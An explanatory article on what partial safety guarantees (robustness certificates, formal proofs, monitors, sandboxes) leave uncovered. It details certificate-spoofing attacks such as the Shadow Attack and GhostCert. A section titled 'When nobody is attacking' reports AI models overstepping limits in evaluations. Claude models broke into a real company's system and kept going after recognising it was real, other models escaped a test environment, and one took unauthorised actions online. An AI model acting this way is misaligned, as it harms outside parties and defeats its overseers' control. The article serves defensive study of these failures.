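# How attackers exploit what partial safety guarantees leave uncovered

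## What a partial guarantee promises and what it leaves out

In AI safety and computer security, a partial guarantee is a claim that a system has a stated property for a stated set of cases, under stated assumptions. Four kinds are common in AI. Robustness certificates cover small changes to an input. Formal proofs cover all or part of a program. Monitors are people or programs that read some of a system's outputs and flag or block bad ones. Sandboxes are computing environments meant to limit what a program can reach. The cases for which a guarantee holds form its covered region. Everything else the system can encounter or do is the uncovered remainder, and a guarantee can be true even when all the damage happens there.

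Image classifiers give a simple example. Changes to a picture's pixels that are too small for a person to see can make a classifier change its label. To address this, certified classifiers issue a certificate along with the label. The certificate is a proof (sometimes with a small stated chance of error) that every picture within a set distance of this one gets the same label. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) made a large change instead, lightening and darkening a picture so smoothly that it still looked natural. The classifier got the altered picture's label wrong and issued a certificate for a distance of 0.24, compared with only 0.13 for the original. The certificate was correct, because every picture within 0.24 of the altered one did get the same wrong label.

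### The general form

A partial guarantee means that system S has property P for every case x in a covered region D, if assumptions A hold.

The parts of a partial guarantee come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) starts with the simplest claim, M ⊨ P, "the model M satisfies the property P", where M might be a program and P the property that it never gets stuck waiting for itself. Verifiers often add a description of the surroundings and write E, M ⊨ P, which makes their assumptions explicit, such as those about the operating system around a piece of driver code. For machine learning, Wing proposes D, M ⊨ P, where D describes the data. A traditional proof aims to cover all inputs, but an image classifier only needs to work on the kinds of data that the world produces, so a sensible proof about a learned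 model is partial from the start. Someone still has to describe data that nobody has seen yet, and Wing asks how anyone can trust that description, since its assumptions may be the same ones that went into building the model.

The assumptions about the surroundings are no easier to state. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, point out that for a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. They suggest that designers look for assumptions that are enough to guarantee the property, and that the car check them as it drives. But assumptions that a car can check quickly may have to be stronger than the proof needs, and the guarantee then holds in fewer situations.

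*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies the same scheme to whole AI systems. It uses a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a specification (the precise statement of the property to prove) and a verifier that produces the proof or a bound on the risk. The world model is supposed to include every potential future effect that bears on the specification, which is a demanding requirement. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, makes the dependence on assumptions explicit, stating that formal verification gives "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions".

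The four kinds of guarantee differ mostly in where they are limited. For a robustness certificate, D is a norm ball, which contains all inputs within a set distance of a given input under a chosen measure of distance. A proof about software usually concerns one component, so S is narrow. A monitor covers only the channels it reads, where a channel is any route, intended or not, by which a system can pass on information or affect something. A sandbox depends heavily on A, especially the assumption that someone set up the machine as planned.

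### Four ways to be outside

Each term in the sentence leaves its own opening.

- The case x is not in D. The altered photograph lay too far from the original for the original's certificate to reach it.
- The harm is not a failure of P. The designers of one prepaid electricity meter, described by Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan’s Computer*, protected the amount encoded in a payment token but left its tariff code open, so that a token with a tiny tariff could run a meter almost for ever.
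- An assumption in A is false. A self-driving car's record of safe miles loses its force, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, if human drivers grow more aggressive around such cars.
- The harm passes through something that is not part of S. Satellite-television pirates, in another of Anderson and Needham's cases, replaced the chip that relayed messages inside the decoder, and the broadcaster's order to disable an unpaid card never got through.

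The wording of a guarantee determines which opening a failure belongs to. The meter's property was too narrow if its designers counted the whole token as the system, but if they counted only the encoded amount, the tariff code was outside the system. The altered photograph falls outside in two ways. It is too far from the original picture for that picture's certificate to cover it. It also has its own certificate, where distance is not a problem, but that certificate covers the wrong property because it establishes only that the label stays the same, not that the label is right.

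*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), which argues that certification does not yet amount to security, describes an extreme case: a classifier that gives every picture the same label with the same confidence. It would earn a certificate on every input and be useless. The *Singapore Consensus* distinguishes verification, which checks whether the builders built the system correctly, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system. The constant classifier passes verification easily, and only validation would reveal the problem.

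### Exploiting a gap and breaking a guarantee

Ghiasi and colleagues exploited the guarantee's limits by causing an error it had never excluded, so the guarantee stayed true. Breaking a guarantee, by contrast, means showing that it was false, either because the proof contains a mistake or because the program that checked the proof accepted something it should have refused. A verifier is sound if whatever it declares true is true, so a break is a failure of soundness somewhere. An occasional wrong certificate is not a break if the certificate came with a stated chance of error and the error rate stays within it.

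A break and an exploit need different repairs. After a break, someone has to correct the proof or the checker, and every other guarantee from the same checker is suspect. After an exploit, there is nothing in the proof to correct, because even a flawless checker would have passed the altered photograph. The defender can extend the coverage, add another defence, or stop relying on the guarantee for that purpose.

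Sometimes it is hard to tell which has happened. Cullen and colleagues point to differential privacy, a family of methods that add noise to published statistics so that nobody can pick out an individual. When researchers in that field examined how people would deploy these methods, they ran into rounding errors, and others developed attacks on floating-point arithmetic, the approximate arithmetic that computers use for fractions. A theorem about exact numbers is still true after such an attack, because it assumed exact arithmetic and the computer didn't use it. But if a supplier had claimed the guarantee for the running code, then the claim was wrong and the attacker broke it.

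### Why coverage against random faults misleads

People often state coverage as a percentage, which helps estimate the risk from accidents but not from an attacker who knows the gaps. Suppose a sandboxed program has 10,000 network routes for sending data out, and the sandbox provably blocks 9,990 of them. A fault that sends data through a random route has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting it out. In 100 independent random tries, the chance that data gets out at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. An attacker who knows one of the ten open routes gets data out on the first try.

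An attacker who doesn't know which routes are open isn't slowed down very much either. Trying routes without repeats, they will find an open one after about 909 attempts on average, and can then reuse it or tell others about it. If the defender closes five of the ten open routes, random faults get through half as often, but an attacker who knows one of the remaining five can get in as easily as before.

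Researchers can measure the same effect in classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) added random noise to a photograph of a panda and gave the noisy copies to a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. A typical copy lay at a distance of 31.4 from the original, and the classifier mistook 0.1% of the copies for a miniature poodle. When they searched for such an error instead of waiting for random noise to produce one, they found it at a distance of 0.189, more than 160 times nearer.

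The reason is geometric. Noise of strength σ moves a picture by roughly σ in each of n independent directions, where n is the number of pixel values, so the total distance is about σ√n. That is a long way when n is large. But hardly any of the movement goes in the one direction that leads to the error. If the boundary between the two labels is flat, and a fraction μ of noisy copies fall on the wrong side, then the nearest error is at distance

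d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number of dimensions has dropped out. For the panda, with σ = 0.08 and μ = 0.001, the formula gives 0.246, which is not far from the 0.189 that the search found. Real boundaries are not flat, but Ford and colleagues found that most of their test pictures came close to the formula. When they let the search settle for any wrong label at all, it found an error on the panda at 0.024.

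So an error rate of one in a thousand and a very short distance to the nearest error can both describe the same gap. A tester who samples at random measures only the error rate, which is the more reassuring of the two.

Anderson and Needham describe ordinary engineering as programming Murphy's computer, which goes wrong by accident, and security as programming Satan's computer, which gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. In their own field, flaws that only an accident would expose have gone unnoticed for years. A serious flaw in one published protocol for exchanging keys took twelve years to come to light, and a flaw in another, which Needham had helped to design, took seventeen. Many motivated people can find a gap much faster. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months before release, and that users got around its safety precautions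 within a day. Passing a test shows that these testers, with these methods, found nothing, but it sets no limit on what a more competent adversary could find.

Probabilistic reasoning still applies when attacks are deliberate. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue this in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, and compare the opposite view to an older and equally mistaken one about software failures. In the example above, suppose the defender thinks there is a 30% chance that a given attacker knows an open route. The chance that this attacker's first try succeeds is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.001, or 30.07%. The calculation is valid, but the 99.9% coverage barely affects the result. The result depends almost entirely on the 30% guess about what the attacker knows, which is also the hardest number to estimate.

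That guess belongs to the threat model, the description of what the defender assumes an attacker can do. Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues (2004), in *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary*, hold that defences must be designed from a realistic threat model. Research on image classifiers mostly made the convenient assumption that the attacker makes only small changes to pixels. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports no real-world example of an attacker limited to changes that nobody can see, and concludes that without certainty about attackers' limits "increasing robustness has no clear relationship to security". This may be slightly too harsh, since Cullen and colleagues grant that even a certificate with gaps improves security by excluding a whole family of attacks at once. They worry that people who rely on the certificate may take the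 word "guarantee" at face value and leave out other defences.

### When nobody is attacking

The examples so far involve outside attackers who want to cause harm. An AI system can also end up outside what a guarantee covers while doing its assigned task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this happened to the company's Claude models. The task was to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the tests. In one test, the invented target company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude had difficulty reaching the simulated company, found the real one, and broke into it.

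An assumption in A was false, and a program that was trying everything to reach its target found the opening before the people in charge did. No outsider had picked it out. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, but they did it by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas the Claude models had an open path.

Anthropic counted six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six came from the one test in which the target's name pointed straight to the open route, so the low overall rate is a poor guide to the risk in that test. Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident from that set. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

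Calling this "pursuing the task" does not excuse the model, because in all four of those runs Claude recognised at some point that the target was real and carried on. Anthropic at first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, it later also named motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions as alignment problems. A threat model that lists only hostile people leaves out an AI model that behaves this way. Unlike an outside attacker, who has to want the harm and usually has to find a way in, the AI model is already inside and needs only a goal that the gap happens to serve. Optimisation pressure, meaning repeated search or training that favours whatever scores best, can push it further towards using the gap.

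A sandbox can also work as intended and still not prevent unauthorised actions. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken such actions on the live internet during one of its tests. eSecurity Planet notes that the testers had deliberately enabled network access, and that the institute found no escape from the sandbox and no real-world harm. The sandbox did not limit what the model did over the connection the testers had opened.

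## How a robustness certificate is computed and how small a region it covers

A robustness certificate defines the region it covers more precisely than the other three kinds of partial guarantee do. The region's size is a single number, the certified radius, so anyone can work out which changes to a picture fall inside it. Surprisingly few changes to a picture of ordinary size are small enough to be covered.

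Researchers developed certificates in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certification by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), describes how two research groups, around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, found this weakness independently. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can calculate how each pixel affects its scores, then change all the pixels at once in the direction that favours a wrong label. The change to each pixel is invisible, but the effects of tens of thousands of changes add up. One remedy, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples to the training data. This makes classifiers harder to fool, but trainers can only include the alterations that their own search finds, and an attacker with a better search may find others. A certificate covers every input in the norm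 ball, so it doesn't depend on a search.

### Distance between two pictures

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Suppose that they run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). Image files usually store them in 256 levels, so one level is 1/255, or about 0.004. If δ is the list of changes that turn one picture into another, there are two common ways to measure its size:

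- the ℓ2 distance, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- the ℓ∞ distance, ‖δ‖∞ = the largest single |δᵢ|

An ℓ∞ ball sets the same limit on the change to each number in the input. An ℓ2 ball limits the combined size of the changes, so an attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one number by 255 levels, 100 numbers by 25 levels, or 1,000 numbers by 8.

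### Certifying a picture by vote

The method in their title, randomised smoothing, works with any classifier f and builds a new one, g, out of it. To label a picture x, g adds random noise to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and takes the most frequent label. In symbols,

g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I),

so each of the 150,528 numbers gets its own Gaussian noise of strength σ. The certificate belongs to g. The original f may be as fragile as ever.

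Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so a program estimates them:

1. It runs f on 100 noisy copies and takes the most frequent label, A, as its candidate.
2. It runs f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and counts the votes for A.
3. From the count it computes p_A, a lower bound on the true probability of A. The method for doing this gives too high a bound at most once in 1,000 runs.
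4. If p_A is above one half, it returns A and a certified radius. If the vote is too close for that, it abstains.

The radius, in ℓ2 distance, is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other label and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Take σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16. In practice the program sets p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). A weaker majority certifies much less. With p_A = 0.6 the radius falls to 0.13.

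To see where the formula comes from, imagine that an attacker moves the picture by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies cross into regions where f gives another label. The program knows what share of the original cloud had label A, but not where the boundaries are. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst possible arrangement is a flat boundary at right angles to the move. In that case A's share drops to

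Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which reaches one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This is the same expression that Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to the nearest error. They assumed a flat boundary as an approximation. Here it is the worst case, which turns the estimate into a guarantee, though only for the vote g. The proof also works in the other direction: for any move longer than R, there is some classifier with the same vote shares whose answer changes. So the votes alone can't justify a larger region.

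The number of votes limits the certified radius. Suppose f gives label A everywhere, so the true radius is infinite. After n unanimous votes, the best lower bound on the probability of A at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000 this is 0.99993, which gives a certified radius of 3.8σ. Ten times as many votes would raise it to about 4.3σ. Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples per picture.

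Stronger noise increases the largest radius that can be certified, but it also obscures the picture. On ImageNet, the classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of pictures correctly, and the one with σ = 1.00 only 44%.

Within the radius, the guarantee rules out a different answer but not an abstention. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can push the vote so close to a tie that the program keeps abstaining, which may be all the attacker wants if the classifier is supposed to stop something. The guarantee also assumes that the program draws fresh noise for every query and that the attacker doesn't know this noise when choosing the alteration, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) makes explicit.

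### Bounds that follow the network's arithmetic

Interval bound propagation, which needs no votes, usually starts from an ℓ∞ ball, in which each input number lies within r of its original value. It then goes through the network layer by layer, computing the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take. If a neuron computes 2a − 3b, and a and b both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, its value lies between 2(0.4) − 3(0.6) = −1 and 2(0.6) − 3(0.4) = 0. At the end, each label has a range of possible scores. If the winning label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, every picture in the ball is certain to get the same answer, rounding errors aside.

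The ranges are often far too wide because the method treats values as independent when they aren't. If two neurons both output a, whose range is 0.2 wide, and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width builds up from layer to layer until the ranges of the labels overlap and the method certifies nothing. Convex relaxation tracks some of the dependencies with linear inequalities, which gives tighter ranges but takes more computation. Cullen and colleagues note that both methods need an extra term in training to keep the ranges narrow and work only for certain kinds of network. They judge that the methods need too much time and memory to be feasible for complex networks or high-dimensional data. Computing an exact answer is even harder, because the problem is NP-complete for standard networks and the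 running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Lipschitz certificates instead limit how fast the scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L × d. Suppose that the winning label's score is ahead of the runner-up's by a margin M. Then, in ℓ2 distance,

R = M / (√2 L).

The √2 is there because the winner's score can fall while the runner-up's rises. One ordinary run of the network gives M, so once L is known, the certificate takes almost no further computation. Finding a useful L is hard. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid bound, but usually one far too large to be useful. If ten layers can each double a change, the product is 1,024, and a margin of 3 certifies a radius of 0.002. With L = 1, the same margin would certify a radius of 2.1.

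Designers therefore build networks in which no layer can enlarge a change. They mostly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. They also have to train for large margins, or the certificates will be correct but cover almost no changes. These restrictions kept the networks small for years. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reached two billion parameters by adjusting the orthogonal matrices directly during training, and accuracy was still rising with size. But its best network correctly labels only 57% of unaltered ImageNet pictures.

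This method cannot certify most current language models because they rely on attention. Attention multiplies parts of the input by one another, so in its standard form it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (the type of network built around attention) with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older type used for images.

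### What fits inside the ball

A radius in one distance implies a radius in the other. If no number changes by more than r, the sum of squares is at most nr², so

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n ‖δ‖∞.

An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore covers every change of up to R/√n per number, and no more than that if all the numbers change by the same amount. For the 224 by 224 picture, √n is about 388, so the example's radius of 1.16 allows a change of 1.16/388 = 0.003 per number, about three quarters of one level. Brightening the whole picture by a single level, which nobody could see, moves it a distance of 388/255 = 1.52, outside the ball. Yet the ball contains a picture in which one of the 150,528 numbers changes from 0 to 1.

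More votes or more noise won't close this gap. Research on ℓ∞ attacks commonly allows each pixel value to change by up to eight levels. An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 12.2 to cover all such changes. Since the radius can't exceed 3.8σ, the noise level σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the range from dark to bright, which would make the picture unrecognisable. The noisy copies also lie far outside the certified region. With σ = 0.5, their typical distance from the original is σ√n = 194, which is 167 times the certified radius.

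Small shifts and rotations also take an image outside the certified radius. If the left half of a picture is black and the right half is white, moving the edge one pixel to the right turns one pixel in each of the 224 rows from white to black. Each pixel has three colour values, so 672 values change by 1, and the distance is √672 = 25.9, or 22 times the radius. Rotating the same picture by one degree around its centre moves the ends of the edge by about two pixels, and the distance is again more than 20. A photograph with softer edges would change less, but even with a tenth of this contrast, a one-pixel shift would produce a distance of 2.6, about twice the radius.

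A classifier can still label a picture outside the ball correctly, and many do so when a picture is shifted by one pixel. But any confidence in this comes from testing, not from the certificate.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius or beyond. Most of the recent progress with smoothing has come from diffusion models, image generators trained to remove noise. The diffusion model cleans up each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it for the vote. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the cleaned copies still differ from real photographs in ways that confuse the classifier, and they trained the classifier on the worst cases. In *Robust Representation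 Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to give noisy and clean pictures similar internal representations, which makes the separate cleaning step unnecessary.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet by ℓ2 radius. The network or the noise level may differ from one radius to the next.

| Source | 0.14 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Work to certify one picture |
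|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | – | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% | 110 seconds |
| Lei and colleagues, smoothing | – | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – | 101 seconds |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, smoothing | – | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% | 10,000 noisy copies |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing | 56.1% | – | – | – | – | 2,000 runs of the network |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz | 41.2% | – | 22.4% | – | – | 1 run of the network |

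There has been real progress since 2019, but the highest figures are uncertain. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so chance alone could move their 64% by about nine points either way. They also list an older diffusion method at 54% for radius 1.0, while Lei and colleagues measured 41.4% for the same method with a different classifier. Part of the gap between the two papers may therefore not come from their new methods.

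If every number in a picture can change, even the largest ℓ2 radius in the table, 3.0, guarantees the classification only for changes of just under two levels per number. Fewer than a third of the test pictures are certified at that radius. A radius of 0.14 (36/255), a standard choice in Lipschitz research, covers less than a tenth of a level per number.

Certification is also slow. At 101 seconds per picture on one graphics processor, certifying a minute of video at 30 frames per second would take about 50 hours. That is already much faster than one earlier diffusion method, which took 52 minutes for a single picture when Lei and colleagues timed it. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method 9 to 12 times faster than the leading diffusion-based ones, although the diffusion-based methods still certify more of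 ImageNet. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that can certify the tiny pictures of the CIFAR-10 collection on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

Labelling a picture without certifying it is much quicker. Cohen and colleagues did it in 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies, but their method abstained on 12% of pictures. If a deployed system only labels pictures, it has no certificate for any of them, even if its developers quote a certified accuracy from a laboratory test.

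Zargarbashi and colleagues save time by weakening the guarantee. They replace the certificate with a faster test and tune it on sample data to limit one kind of failure, in which the test approves an input whose label an attacker has flipped. On average, this happens for at most 5% of all future inputs. In their ImageNet experiment, the actual rate was 2.3%, and the test took one run of the network instead of 1,950. But the 5% limit is an average over all inputs and does not limit the failure rate for a particular picture or class. The failures may cluster, and an attacker who finds out where can concentrate on those pictures.

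### Certificates for rotations, other shapes and text

Rotations can lie outside a ball measured in pixel changes, so *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) measures them in degrees. It assumes an attacker who applies a known transformation and chooses its strength, such as the angle or the change in brightness. The threat is realistic, since random brightness changes of up to 40% cut one ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. The defence, transformation-specific smoothing, takes a vote over randomly transformed copies of the image where that works, and certifies the prediction for a range of strengths.

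The voting method works well for transformations that combine neatly. Blurring a picture twice, for example, is equivalent to one stronger blur, so the mathematics of the vote works for blur as well as noise. Rotations are harder because the turned pixels fall between grid points and the computer has to interpolate, so two turns of 10 degrees don't give quite the same picture as one turn of 20. Li and colleagues sample many angles and prove a limit on how much the picture can differ at the angles in between. They certified 30.4% of ImageNet test pictures against any rotation of up to 30 degrees either way.

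That region is much larger than a norm ball but very thin, because it contains only the pictures that one rotation formula produces from one original. Someone who tilts the camera gets a slightly different picture, with new content at the corners, and the certificate doesn't cover it. The method can handle some combinations, such as a rotation with a brightness change, but only those the designers included.

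Certifying several norms at once may add little coverage. An ℓ2 certificate already implies one in ℓ∞, as shown above, and one of the same radius in ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes. A separate ℓ∞ certificate may be larger than the implied one, and the covered region is then the two balls together. The shifted edge still lies outside both, since some pixels go from white to black and its ℓ∞ distance is therefore 1, the maximum. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), noise that is stronger in some directions than in others can also certify regions that are longer in some directions. Such a region may fit the classifier better, but it is still a neighbourhood of one picture.

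Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so the natural measure for text is edit distance, the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. A vote can work here too if the program randomly deletes each word with probability q instead of adding noise. If an attacker has made k edits, the deletions remove every trace of them with probability qᵏ, leaving a text that the original could also have produced. The vote share of any label can therefore change by at most 1 − qᵏ. With q = 0.9 and a 99% majority, the label is safe against six edits, because its guaranteed share is 0.99 − (1 − 0.9⁶) = 0.52, which is still above one half. With seven edits, the guaranteed share falls to 0.47. The drawback of deleting so many words is that the classifier has to recognise the text from about a tenth of them.

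Some text certificates cover only insertions or only deletions. As Zargarbashi and colleagues point out, protection against inserted words requires a certificate that covers deletions, because the defender has only the altered text and would have to delete words from it to get back to the original.

Edit distance is a poor measure of difference in meaning. A paraphrase can keep the meaning while replacing nearly every word, which puts it far outside any region of six edits. But "the film was good" and "the film was not good" are only one edit apart. A film review classifier certified against a single edit to either sentence must give both the same label, so it mislabels one of them.

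## Wrong answers that carry a valid certificate

A certificate establishes only that the classifier gives the same answer for nearby inputs, not that the answer is right or that nobody has altered the input. Cullen and colleagues describe a constant classifier that gives the same label a probability of 0.75 for every picture. With noise of strength σ = 0.5, every picture, even random static, therefore gets a certified radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.34. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this classifier would be right about once in a thousand pictures.

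Useful classifiers have a milder form of the same problem. The voting procedure abstains unless it can certify some radius, so every wrong answer a smoothed classifier gives comes with a certificate, whether or not anyone attacked. Researchers can exclude these cases from certified accuracy because they have the correct labels, but the user of a deployed system has only the picture, the answer and the radius. Cullen and colleagues point out that, for this user, the radius could be the distance from an untouched picture to the nearest successful attack, from an attacked picture to another wrong label, or from an attacked picture back to the correct label.

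### Attacks that aim for the certificate

Most adversarial examples make the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so they lie close to a boundary between labels. A smoothed classifier tends to abstain there or certify only a tiny radius. To get a large radius, an attacker has to move the picture deep into the region with the wrong label. Ghiasi and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this attack, called certificate spoofing.

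The Shadow Attack drops the usual limit on the size of the change and instead avoids changes that people notice, such as abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large overall shifts, and unequal changes to red, green and blue. It also looks for a picture whose noisy copies nearly all get the same wrong label, because the certified radius depends on the vote across all the copies. The attack found an adversarial example for every test picture on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. A stricter version, which could only lighten or darken pixels, succeeded on 98.5%.

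The table gives the mean certified radius of untouched pictures and of attacked ones.

| Pictures | Noise σ | Untouched | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked pictures had larger radii on average. That is true of CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the attacked pictures had clearly smaller radii at the two higher noise levels. This may be because the ImageNet attack tried only ten wrong labels per picture to save computation, and a fuller search might have found larger radii.

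A defender could try to detect attacks by rejecting every picture with a radius below 0.5. If the radii are roughly normally distributed, the published averages and spreads imply that on ImageNet at σ = 0.5 this rule would reject about three in ten untouched pictures and accept about a quarter of the attacked ones. On CIFAR-10 at the same noise level, it would accept about 86% of the attacked pictures and only 45% of the untouched ones. Cullen and colleagues allow that attacked pictures may tend to have smaller certificates, but they call this a heuristic with no theory behind it.

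Spoofing also works on certificates that don't rely on a random vote. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked CROWN-IBP, which is based on interval bound propagation and involves no sampling. They used CIFAR-10 networks built for an ℓ∞ radius of eight levels. On average, the larger networks gave a correct, certified answer for 29% of the untouched pictures and a wrong, certified answer for 33% of the attacked ones. Adversarial training didn't prevent spoofing. A smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier trained that way certified an average radius of 0.60 for untouched pictures and 0.65 for attacked ones.

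An attacker who wants a wrong label with a certificate must change the picture more than one who only wants a wrong label. The certified regions around two pictures with different labels can't overlap, because a picture in both would need two labels. If the original picture has a certified radius r, and the attacker wants a wrong label with a certified radius R, the altered picture must be at least r + R away from the original. This limit helps only if people or other checks would notice a change of that size. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) argues that a certificate may also help the attacker find a good target.

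### Smaller changes against stronger defences

In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) tried to spoof certificates with smaller changes to the picture. Their attack, GhostCert, changes only the parts of a picture that matter most to the classifier, and it follows the outlines of objects so that the change blends in. It assumes the attacker has full access to the model. For each setting, they attacked 100 ImageNet pictures that the defence had labelled correctly and certified before the attack.

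In one example, the original picture had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack moved it a distance of 13.28 and obtained a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.14. GhostCert moved it only 4 and obtained a radius of 1.23. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel picture, a change of 13.28 would be about nine levels per colour value, and a change of 4 would be less than three. Even the smaller change is well above the minimum possible distance of 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63, so the geometry leaves room for subtler attacks. A radius of 1.23 is the largest that 1,000 votes can certify at σ = 0.5, so apparently every noisy copy got the wrong label.

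Vo and colleagues tested three defences: a single smoothed network, an ensemble of three networks that vote, and DensePure, a diffusion-based smoothing method. The ensemble did well against the older Shadow Attack but not against the new attack, GhostCert. At σ = 0.25, when any wrong label would do, the Shadow Attack succeeded on about 40% of pictures and GhostCert on nearly all of them. When the attacker needed one particular wrong label, the Shadow Attack succeeded on just over 20% and GhostCert on more than 80%.

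The second pair of figures is better evidence of spoofing. When the attacker would accept any wrong label, the paper's appendix counts an attack as successful if the defence did not certify the original label, even if it abstained. When the attacker chooses the label, only a certificate for that label counts. Stronger noise made such certificates harder to obtain. In a small run of 20 pictures against the ensemble at σ = 0.5, GhostCert obtained the chosen label for 30% of them at a distance of 10 and for none at a distance of 2.

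Vo and colleagues conclude that DensePure held up best. At σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded against it 30% to 100% of the time, depending on the distance allowed, while the Shadow Attack succeeded 30% to 65% of the time. GhostCert's spoofed radii were comparable to the Shadow Attack's or slightly smaller. All the results they report for DensePure count any wrong label as a success, so they don't show how often an attacker could make it certify a chosen label.

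Some attacks that failed to spoof a certificate still stopped the classifier from answering. With the single network at a noise level of σ = 0.5 and a distance of 2, 84% of attempts to obtain a chosen label ended in an abstention, but only 8% did at the two other noise levels.

Vo and colleagues also asked people which of two attacked pictures looked more natural. People preferred GhostCert's picture to the Shadow Attack's 74% of the time when the allowed distance was 2, 69% at 4, and about 60% at distances from 6 to 10. This shows that GhostCert is less conspicuous than the Shadow Attack, but not that people would overlook it, because nobody compared the attacked pictures with the originals.

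### When the right answer changes inside the ball

Spoofing moves the picture outside the original's certified ball. A classifier can also fail inside the ball if the ball is so large that the correct label changes within it. The certificate then guarantees a mistake, because the classifier must give the same answer as it gave for the original, even though the picture shows something else. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such pictures invariance-based adversarial examples.

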